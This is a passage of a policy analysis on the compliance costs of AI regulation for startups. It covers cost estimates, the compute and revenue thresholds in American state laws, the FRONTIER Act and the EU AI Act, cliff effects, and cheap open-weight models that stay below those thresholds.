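The estimates so far are all forecasts. Wu and Liu report a company's own spending, which is rarer, in *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back* (Kennedy School Review). They draw on first-hand experience with PerceptIn, a Californian startup founded in 2016 that ran small self-driving vehicles.

Officials in a European city asked PerceptIn for a plan covering 40 risky situations. The company had set aside 20 working days and $10,000, but the job took 400 working days and $200,000. In China, where no testing standard existed, it spent $25,000 a month simulating road conditions to win approval. In Japan it spent $500,000 over more than two years, largely on promotion and marketing to gain the government's confidence. Compliance cost $344,000 per project on average, compared with $150,000 for research and development.

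Critics of American state laws have since misreported the case. A January 2026 opinion piece in Fortune says PerceptIn set out to navigate "America's artificial intelligence regulations" with a budget of $10,000 and ended up with a bill of more than $344,000 per project. The $10,000 was the budget for the European project, which cost $200,000, and the $344,000 is an average across projects. The three cases that Wu and Liu describe were in Europe, China and Japan, and they concern permission to run vehicles on public roads, where a startup would expect close scrutiny with or without an AI law. PerceptIn's experience is therefore poor evidence of what a chatbot company pays under SB 53, though it is useful evidence that a small firm can misjudge the cost of compliance by a factor of 20 when regulators have no settled procedure.

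The article also includes a simple financial model, which Fortune also quotes. In the model, a startup has an operating margin of 13%, keeping 13 cents of each dollar of revenue after expenses. When its fixed compliance cost triples, the margin falls to minus 7%. A large technology company's margin barely changes.

The size of the drop depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. If f is the fixed compliance cost as a share of revenue, a rise of 200% adds 2f to the startup's expenses. The margin falls by 20 percentage points, so

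2f = 20%, and f = 10%

The startup in the model was already spending 15% of its revenue on compliance before anything changed, with 10% going to fixed costs and 5% to variable ones. That is very high for an ordinary software firm, and far above what the American wage data suggest companies spend on all regulation. If fixed costs had started at 1% of revenue, the same tripling would have lowered the margin from 13% to 11%. The model shows that high fixed costs make a startup vulnerable, but it offers no evidence that most startups have them.

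### California's official hours

Government estimates tend to be much lower. Economists working for California estimated the cost of draft rules under the state's consumer privacy law. One would require businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data. Another would require them to tell people about automated decisions on matters such as loans and jobs, and let them opt out.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports the official estimates. A risk assessment would take 120 hours in the first year and cost $6,768 at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour. The rule on automated decisions would take programmers 240 to 360 hours and cost $21,874 to $32,810. Later years would cost 15% to 30% as much. A firm with $3 million in revenue that fell under both rules would therefore spend at most 1.3% of its revenue in the first year.

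Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the official estimates are too low because they assume a business does the work with its own staff, while many small firms would hire contractors. At $148 an hour, a typical rate for a cybersecurity consultant, the risk assessment would cost $17,760. His objection is sound, and it also applies to the 2021 European study.

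Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play the part of a compliance officer and estimate the hours themselves:

| First-year hours | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |

Rinehart takes the results as a sign that governments systematically underestimate the burden. But the chatbots' estimates differ from one another about as much as they differ from California's, and ChatGPT's range for automated decisions starts well below the official one. The chatbots had no records of real compliance work to draw on. Their time estimates were more consistent for later years, when all three were higher than the official figure, so it is plausible that officials underestimate the ongoing work. Rinehart calls all of the estimates "heroic" and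 describes the exercise as a gut check.

His ten-year totals are even less reliable and not worth using, unlike the hours per firm. He puts the official cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion, but the yearly amounts he quotes, $207 million at first and $31 million to $62 million after that, add up to less than $0.8 billion over ten years. His total for automated decisions is also about nine times too high.

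### A survey of delays

The trade group ACT commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, the UK and the United States. According to the survey, the average European or British firm loses between €94,000 and €322,000 a year (about $109,000 to $375,000). ACT campaigns for lighter rules, and its members stand to gain from them.

The sum is an estimate of what firms lose when AI models and products reach the market late, and excludes spending on lawyers or paperwork. ACT blames the delays on privacy and competition law as well as the AI Act. Six in ten European and British firms said they had to wait for access to the newest models. Among developers, 58% reported that regulation had delayed their own products, but so did 44% in the United States, where rules are supposedly lighter.

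Most of the loss consists of savings that firms miss while they wait. ACT multiplies a typical firm's operating expenses of $1.75 million by about 18%, a figure that combines the share of firms that save money with AI, the share facing delays and two similar adjustments. This gives a loss of $313,000 for a one-year delay, but it leaves out how much a firm saves. In the same survey, the median saving in Europe and Britain is 8.9% of costs, and including it would reduce the $313,000 to about $28,000. Adding ACT's separate allowance for lost customers would bring the average annual loss to roughly $38,000 to $90,000, about a quarter to a third of the published range.

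Delay is still a real burden, though most other estimates leave it out. One cause is the time needed to learn technical standards, which set out in detail how a company can satisfy a general legal duty. According to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, applying a single standard can take 6 to 12 months, and European standards bodies were considering about 35 for the AI Act. A large company can assign a team to each relevant standard, while a small firm may have to work through them one at a time.

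### General-purpose and frontier models

The estimates for developers of large models are far lower as a share of spending. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a strict set of duties that the European Parliament wanted to impose on general-purpose models. The estimate covered an extra team of five people to test each model for several months, an outside evaluation, and the documentation and quality system. The Future Society, a nonprofit that favors tighter regulation, used the results to argue for stricter rules than negotiators were then considering.

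| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

These results fit the fixed-cost argument well, because the larger model takes about 33 times the investment but its compliance cost is less than twice as high. The estimate also shares an input with the €400,000 figure. The Future Society takes €330,000 for a quality system from the Commission's 2021 assessment, and Cobbaert's range for setting one up tops out at the same amount.

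An error in the cost estimate matters least for the largest models. If the true cost were ten times higher, it would still be only 0.7% of the investment at 10^26 FLOP, but over 13% at 10^24. The Future Society assumes that every developer has a payroll of €41 million, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022, and buys its chips outright. If a startup trained the smaller model with a payroll of €5 million, the investment would fall to about €24 million and the compliance share would rise to 3.4%. Renting the chips could raise that share further. Article 28b made no exception for models released free under open-source licenses, so an open-weight developer would have faced the same compliance costs.

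The estimate also counts only work beyond what leading companies already did in 2023, so a newcomer without a testing team would pay more. It leaves out the cost of the article's duties to vet training data and log energy use. The Future Society calls its figures back-of-the-envelope calculations.

A second, narrower estimate comes from a rule the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's since-revoked executive order on AI. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the department every three months. Rinehart cites the department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year in total, for between zero and 15 companies. Divided among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about $33,500 at the lawyers' wage of $100.61 an hour that California used. Among five, it is 1,000 hours each. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, whose members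 would have had to file the reports, called the total far too low. The rule covered reporting and answering follow-up questions, so the estimate doesn't include the cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities.

Neither calculation estimates the cost of complying with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's Code of Practice. Together they suggest that writing reports is cheap for a frontier developer and that most of the expense is evaluation staff. The Illinois audits also cover a company's internal controls, so they could cost more than the Future Society's figure of €101,000 to €410,000 for an outside evaluation.

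### What drives the differences

Nobody can yet check the main European figures against real spending, because the high-risk duties have not begun. Until then, the most relevant estimates for a startup building a high-risk product are those for a firm without a quality system, plus legal fees. Neither the 17% nor the €400,000 applies to a startup whose product falls outside the high-risk list. The table below shows how much each choice of method or subject can change an estimate.

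| What differs | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | €18,629 per system, after deducting what firms already do | €29,277 per system, for a firm starting from nothing |
| Share of systems covered | €3.1 billion over five years, if 10% are high-risk | €31 billion, if all are |
| One-off or yearly cost | €71,400 a year for upkeep of a quality system | Up to €330,050 to set one up |
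| Per system or per firm | €301,200 for a firm of 150, counting its actual tasks | €3.98 million for the same firm, counting every €170,000 of revenue as a system |
| Frontier or product rules | 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a general-purpose model | 17% of the value of a high-risk product |
| Who does the work | $6,768 for a California risk assessment by the firm's own staff | $17,760 for the same assessment by a contractor |

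## Compute, spending and revenue thresholds

AI safety laws impose direct costs only on the developers they cover. Lawmakers want to cover developers whose models could cause a catastrophe, but nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists. Lawmakers therefore rely on quantities a developer can count: the computing power and money used for training, and the company's revenue.

### Estimating training compute

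A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, using the formula

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters (another name for weights) and D the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those.

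Two models in Meta's Llama 3.1 family make good examples. One has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and the other has 405 billion and trained on 15.6 trillion:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU has two compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that can generate text, speech, images or video generally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, though its provider can argue otherwise. The smaller Llama model exceeds only the lower EU threshold, while the larger one exceeds both. Neither reaches the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The larger model would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach it.

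For a sense of what these lines mean in money, suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour:

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it marks | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU line for general-purpose models | $140,000 |
| 6.3 × 10^24 | 70-billion-parameter example | $9 million |
| 10^25 | EU line for systemic risk | $14 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 405-billion-parameter example | $53 million |
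| 10^26 | Line in the three state laws | $139 million |

These sums leave out staff, data and failed experiments. Even so, a startup or a well-funded university group could afford to cross the lowest threshold, while very few organizations could afford to cross the highest.

The EU's thresholds have no revenue test, so a startup that trains a model above 10^25 takes on the systemic-risk duties with only a few concessions to its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, as CSIS notes in its comparison. (The same comparison defines FLOPs as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed. The laws count the total, however long training takes.)

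The formula covers a single training run, but the American laws count more than that. Under AGORA's copy of SB 53, the total also includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer can therefore cross the threshold gradually. If the original run took 7 × 10^25 operations and each of three major updates took 1.2 × 10^25, the total is 1.06 × 10^26, and the third update makes it a frontier model.

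Whose compute counts toward a threshold matters a great deal to startups that adapt other firms' models. California and New York count the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use. The Illinois General Assembly left those words out and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". The natural reading is the same, but the Illinois wording gives a cautious startup slightly less certainty. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. For the 70-billion-parameter example, that third would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

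### Adding a financial test

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It would also have covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. These figures are from the version sent to the governor; some summaries give the fine-tuning threshold as 10^25 operations.

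The cost test would have exempted more models as computing got cheaper. A run of 10^26 operations costs $139 million at $2 an hour and is covered, but at $1.40 an hour it costs $97 million and is exempt, though the model is just as capable. The test would have increasingly spared small developers, but it would also have exempted models that lawmakers had once thought dangerous enough to regulate.

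New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also used a spending threshold. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. Governor Hochul objected that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she negotiated brought it into line with California's law.

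All three state laws now use the same two thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 53's revenue threshold was originally $100 million, and a California State Assembly analysis lists the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

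Revenue is a more direct measure than compute of whether a company can afford compliance, but it is an imperfect one. It includes sales of any kind, so a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would count as a large frontier developer. It also includes the revenue of affiliates, which stops a company from avoiding the threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. But an independent laboratory that has raised $2 billion from investors and sold nothing falls below the threshold.

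The test also works with a delay. A developer with revenue of $400 million in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028 would have no large-developer duties until January 2029. The delay would give it time to prepare, but for most of a year one of the largest companies in the field would operate without the full protections for the public.

### Duties above and below $500 million

Every frontier developer has some duties in the three states, and large ones have many more:

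| Duty | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers (California, Illinois) | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |
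| Write, follow and publish a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send officials summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee (New York, Illinois) | No | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor every year (Illinois) | No | Yes, from 2028 |

Smaller developers face little threat of punishment for failing in their duties in at least two of the states. The New York State Senate's text allows civil penalties where "a large frontier developer" breaks the rules, and the penalty section of the Illinois bill, in its engrossed version, has the same limit. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident in New York would still be breaking the law, but the act's main penalty clause wouldn't apply to it.

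Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay the fee from January 1, 2027, a year before it requires a safety framework. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large, whichever is later. Developers get no similar grace period for writing the framework, which is most of what the auditor will examine.

New York charges large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of running its program, although KPMG's comparison of the three laws wrongly lists such a fee only for Illinois. The Illinois agency also divides its costs among large developers, according to Levi and colleagues. Neither New York's statute nor the engrossed Illinois bill specifies whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. If a state's program cost $5 million a year and ten developers split it equally, each would owe $500,000, which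 is 0.1% of revenue for a company with just over $500 million and 0.001% for one with $50 billion. Shares proportional to revenue would be the same percentage for both.

### How many developers are covered

No government has published a count of covered developers. KPMG judged in August 2026 that only a few companies qualify. Sexton's list of seven covers the most capable models, some of which may have used less than 10^26 operations. The EU's higher threshold is 10^25 operations, and the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it by June 2025.

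All such counts are minimums, because they leave out models whose compute can't be estimated. Most leading developers don't disclose how much compute they use, so outsiders estimate it from a model's size and data, the chips its developer owns, or how well the model performs. Better information should come in 2027, when the Illinois agency has to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed statements, though the list won't include smaller frontier developers.

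The number of models above a fixed compute threshold will grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25 FLOP. The number of firms will be lower because one company can have many models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would replace the states' two tiers with three. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored it with Democrat Lori Trahan and three others.

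Its lowest tier covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would publish a report with each model and disclose serious incidents within 72 hours.

The second tier covers developers that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit, and would pay a fee to register with the federal government. The top tier covers developers that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A licensed outside organization would assess their safety work continuously and report on it at least every six months.

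The two financial tests would sort developers quite differently from the states' revenue line. The four hypothetical developers below have each trained a model above 10^26, and their yearly revenue is steady:

| Developer | Revenue per year | AI spending over three years | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product | None | $2 billion | Lower tier | Lowest tier |
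| Growing startup | $100 million | $1.2 billion | Lower tier | Middle tier |
| Supermarket chain | $20 billion | $300 million | Upper tier | Lowest tier |
| Established AI company | $10 billion | $15 billion | Upper tier | Top tier |

The spending test takes the supermarket chain out of the heavier tiers, which seems sensible. The laboratory that has spent $2 billion still falls outside them, because a developer must pass both tests. The growing startup is worse off than under state law, since it would need a framework and an audit even though its revenue is a fifth of the states' threshold. It can presumably afford them, because it had $1.2 billion to spend on AI.

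The bill is in one respect harder on small frontier developers than the state laws, because its penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, apply to every tier. It also counts unauthorized access to a model's weights as a safety incident even if the access doesn't lead to death or injury, which the state laws require. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and not on startups. That is true of the upper tiers, but a startup that trained a model above 10^26 would still fall in the lowest tier.

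According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also bar states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Developers would then face one set of thresholds instead of several. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page showed the bill still in committee in September 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

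### Other bills in late 2026

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that it treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A 10^25 threshold would cover more models than current American law does. At the prices used above, training a model that large costs $14 million in chip rental, and the larger Llama example, from 2024, used almost four times as much compute. How many startups the threshold would burden depends on whether it is combined with a revenue or spending test.

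Critics on the other side think the draft requires too little of the companies it covers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that outside evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. That would probably help smaller developers by making evaluations cheaper, but they would be cheaper because evaluators could compete by offering easy ones.

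Michigan and Massachusetts also have frontier bills pending. Michigan's would require outside audits, as the Illinois law does, but CSIS considers it far from final approval.

### Cliff effects

A threshold creates a cliff when a small step across it brings a large new cost. Suppose that the duties of a large frontier developer cost $5 million a year, and that a company with revenue just under $500 million keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. If K is the new cost and m the profit margin, the extra revenue it needs to break even is

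K / m = $5 million / 0.2 = $25 million

The company would be better off at $499 million than anywhere between $500 million and $525 million, so it has a reason to delay a product launch or a few large contracts until the next year.

The incentive is weak for a fast-growing AI company. One that doubles its revenue every year goes from $500 million to $525 million in less than four weeks. A company that grows by 5% a year needs a full year, so it has more reason to wait.

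Companies may be more tempted to stay just under the compute threshold. A firm with $10 billion in revenue takes on all the large-developer duties when it trains its first model with more than 10^26 operations. If it had planned to use 1.05 × 10^26, it could cut the run by 6% and stay exempt, with little effect on the model's abilities. A startup with low revenue has much less reason to do this, because crossing the compute threshold brings it only the lighter duties.

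The FRONTIER Act's spending test could give developers near the threshold a reason to delay safety work, because the Act counts security and evaluation as AI spending. A developer that had spent $990 million over three years could cross the $1 billion line by hiring more safety testers.

There is good evidence from other fields that companies stay below thresholds. In France, firms with at least 50 employees have had to set up a works council and share profits with their staff, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of French firms just below 50 employees between 1995 and 2007, followed by a sharp drop. It estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labor would. However, some of the firms may have been larger than they claimed. A 2010 study by Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier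 for the French statistics office found a much smaller drop at 50 in payroll records than in tax files.

A closer parallel to the Illinois audit comes from American securities law. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required public companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check them. Regulators repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies deliberately stayed below that threshold. These companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and disclosed more bad news than similar firms.

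These companies were much smaller than a frontier developer, and an audit cost them a larger share of their revenue. Nobody has yet shown that an AI developer has deliberately stayed below a threshold to avoid a safety law, and this would be hard to detect because so few developers disclose their compute.

### Softening the cliff

Lawmakers can give a company time to comply after it crosses a threshold. The FRONTIER Act allows 90 days for the framework, audit and registration, while Illinois allows 90 days for the audit alone. An earlier version of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an Assembly analysis, but legislators later dropped the audits. A phase-in helps an unprepared company, but it only postpones the recurring cost.

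A longer measuring period, such as the FRONTIER Act's 36-month window, makes it harder to avoid a threshold by moving sales from one year to the next. In 2020, France adopted an even longer period for many of its staff thresholds, requiring a firm to stay above the threshold for five consecutive calendar years before the duties apply. Five years would be far too long for frontier AI, where a new company can reach the front of the field in two or three.

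Lawmakers could also spread the requirements across several size thresholds, starting with the framework, then adding internal-risk summaries and finally audits. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by reserving continuous outside assessment for its top tier, but a developer entering the middle tier still takes on the framework, the audit and the fee all at once.

Any fixed threshold also needs updating. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the law works for years. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials raise its thresholds but not lower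 them. This would protect small developers from a later expansion, but it would also leave officials unable to respond if cheaper models turn out to be dangerous.

Another option is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example by covering any model within a factor of ten of it. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. It would automatically exempt smaller developers as the largest runs grew. But a developer would need to know how much compute its biggest rival had used, which is usually secret, so the rule would do badly on both points California's officials have to consider.

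## Capable models that cost little to train

Compute and revenue thresholds exempt small developers on the assumption that cheap models are fairly harmless. The exemption helps new companies enter the market. But if a model that cost $6 million to train can help someone break into a hospital's computers just as well as one that cost $600 million, the law does not cover the cheaper one. Governor Newsom made this argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He warned, in a passage quoted by CSIS, that focusing on the largest and most expensive models might give people "a false sense of security" about how well the law controls AI.

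### How capable models end up below a compute threshold

Training compute is a good guide to a model's abilities only while methods stay the same. Better algorithms, distillation and reasoning at run time all let a developer get more ability from the same training compute. Cheaper chips instead let poorer firms buy enough compute to cross a regulatory threshold.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how better algorithms can reduce the computation needed to train a model. It has 2.8 trillion weights, but most of the network is split into 896 parts, called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them. According to Moonshot AI, 104 billion weights are active at any one time. *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's announcement, reports that this and other changes together made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous generation, K2. A gain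 of that size would let a developer do with 4 × 10^25 operations what used to take 10^26, the threshold in the three state laws. Three such gains would reduce the number of operations needed to 6.4 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which someone else has often paid to train. Training a student with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens of a teacher's answers takes 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual formula, or about $83,000 in chip rental at the prices used earlier. Generating the answers takes about two operations per active weight for each token, so a teacher with 37 billion active weights would need another 7.4 × 10^22. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether compute spent on generating training data should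 count toward a threshold. In this example, counting it would move the student from below the EU's line for general-purpose models to above it. Neither total includes the compute used to train the teacher.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually do better the longer they work. Some of the cost therefore moves from the developer, who trains the model once, to whoever runs it. OpenAI released the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

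Longer reasoning makes up for only some of a small model's weaknesses. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4-Flash model, with 13 billion active weights, roughly matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests when given the most time to think. It trailed the larger V4-Pro on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step tasks. Training a model to reason can also be cheap. For MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, this stage took three weeks on 512 chips and cost $0.53 million, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

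*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford report that hardware costs have been falling by about 30% a year. If that continued, a training run of 10^26 operations, which costs $139 million in the earlier example, would cost $48 million after three years and $23 million after five. A fixed compute threshold can therefore become both too strict, because it catches more small firms, and too lax, because better methods let capable models stay under it. The states' revenue test reduces the first problem but does not address the second.

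Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score, which shows how loosely ability now follows compute:

| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

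GPT-4 is above the EU's training-compute threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth as much compute, which puts it well below the threshold, but it scores 20 points higher than GPT-4. By comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even if the true figure were a tenth of that estimate, Grok 4 would have used almost nine times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

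### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3, released with open weights in December 2024, is the best-documented cheap model. It has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This total is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the American threshold. Using all 671 billion weights in the formula would give 6 × 10^25, so an outsider who doesn't know how many are active can badly misjudge a model's legal status. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculated a similar total, 2.9 × 10^24, and concluded that DeepSeek had not escaped the normal relationship between a model's size and its cost.

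The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Almost all of those hours went to the main training stage, which took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The later training that shapes how a model responds to users took only 5,000 hours of chip time.

The figure became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many people took that number for the full cost of catching up with American companies. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and the experiments that tested the design and the data. The figure also omits salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. CSIS says that hundreds of experiments led up to the final run and that the overall cost seems to have been much higher, though DeepSeek's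 report doesn't give a total.

Total spending is the better guide to whether a developer can afford safety work. The Future Society estimates that complying with strict duties for a model trained with 10^24 operations would cost €0.8 million, which is about a sixth of the cost of V3's final run but less than 1% of a research budget of, say, $100 million. The cost of the final run is more useful for judging how many others could build a similar model. DeepSeek published its methods, so an imitator can skip many of the failed experiments, although it still needs good engineers. Anyone who only wants to adapt V3 can download the weights and pay nothing for the original training.

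### The best open-weight models in late 2026

The most capable open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese companies, and most estimates put them four to ten months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of overall ability found an average lag of four months. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable, since developers can tune their models to public tests.

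Governments have concentrated on hacking, one of the dangers that the frontier laws name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The American government's testing center, CAISI, rated GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it used the same base model, and every improvement came from further training. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

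Some of these models also compete commercially. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, whereas hardly anyone used R1 for valuable work. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed the strongest closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but still charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out was not a discount price.

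Even the largest of these models are probably below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active weights, on 33 trillion tokens. That took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% short of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Later training stages would probably put V4-Pro over the EU threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that these stages use 10% to 20% of a model's total compute, which would bring V4-Pro's total to between 1.1 and 1.2 × 10^25. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens, K3 would have taken about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. It would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

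Reliable revenue figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot are scarce, but their revenue hardly matters under the state laws, which apply the $500 million revenue test only to developers above the compute threshold. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, but its large Qwen3-Max model took 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. That is below the threshold, so on this evidence Alibaba isn't a frontier developer. In the EU, Moonshot's K3 probably falls under the systemic-risk duties regardless of the company's revenue.

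### Do rich firms reach dangerous abilities first?

Defenders of high thresholds reply to Newsom that the first model with any given dangerous ability will come from a rich company. Recent experience mostly supports them. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, from two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the law makes rich companies test their models and report what they find, everyone else gets some warning before a cheap model has the same abilities. Software companies can use the months in between to fix weaknesses.

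The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, however, reports AISI's concern that defenders have less time to prepare. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop such attacks.

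A few months may be enough to repair software, but preparing for a biological threat takes longer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Kimi K2.5 reached o3's overall score on Epoch AI's index nine months after o3's release. K2.5 may be weaker in virology, which the index doesn't measure, but the state laws wouldn't require its developer to check.

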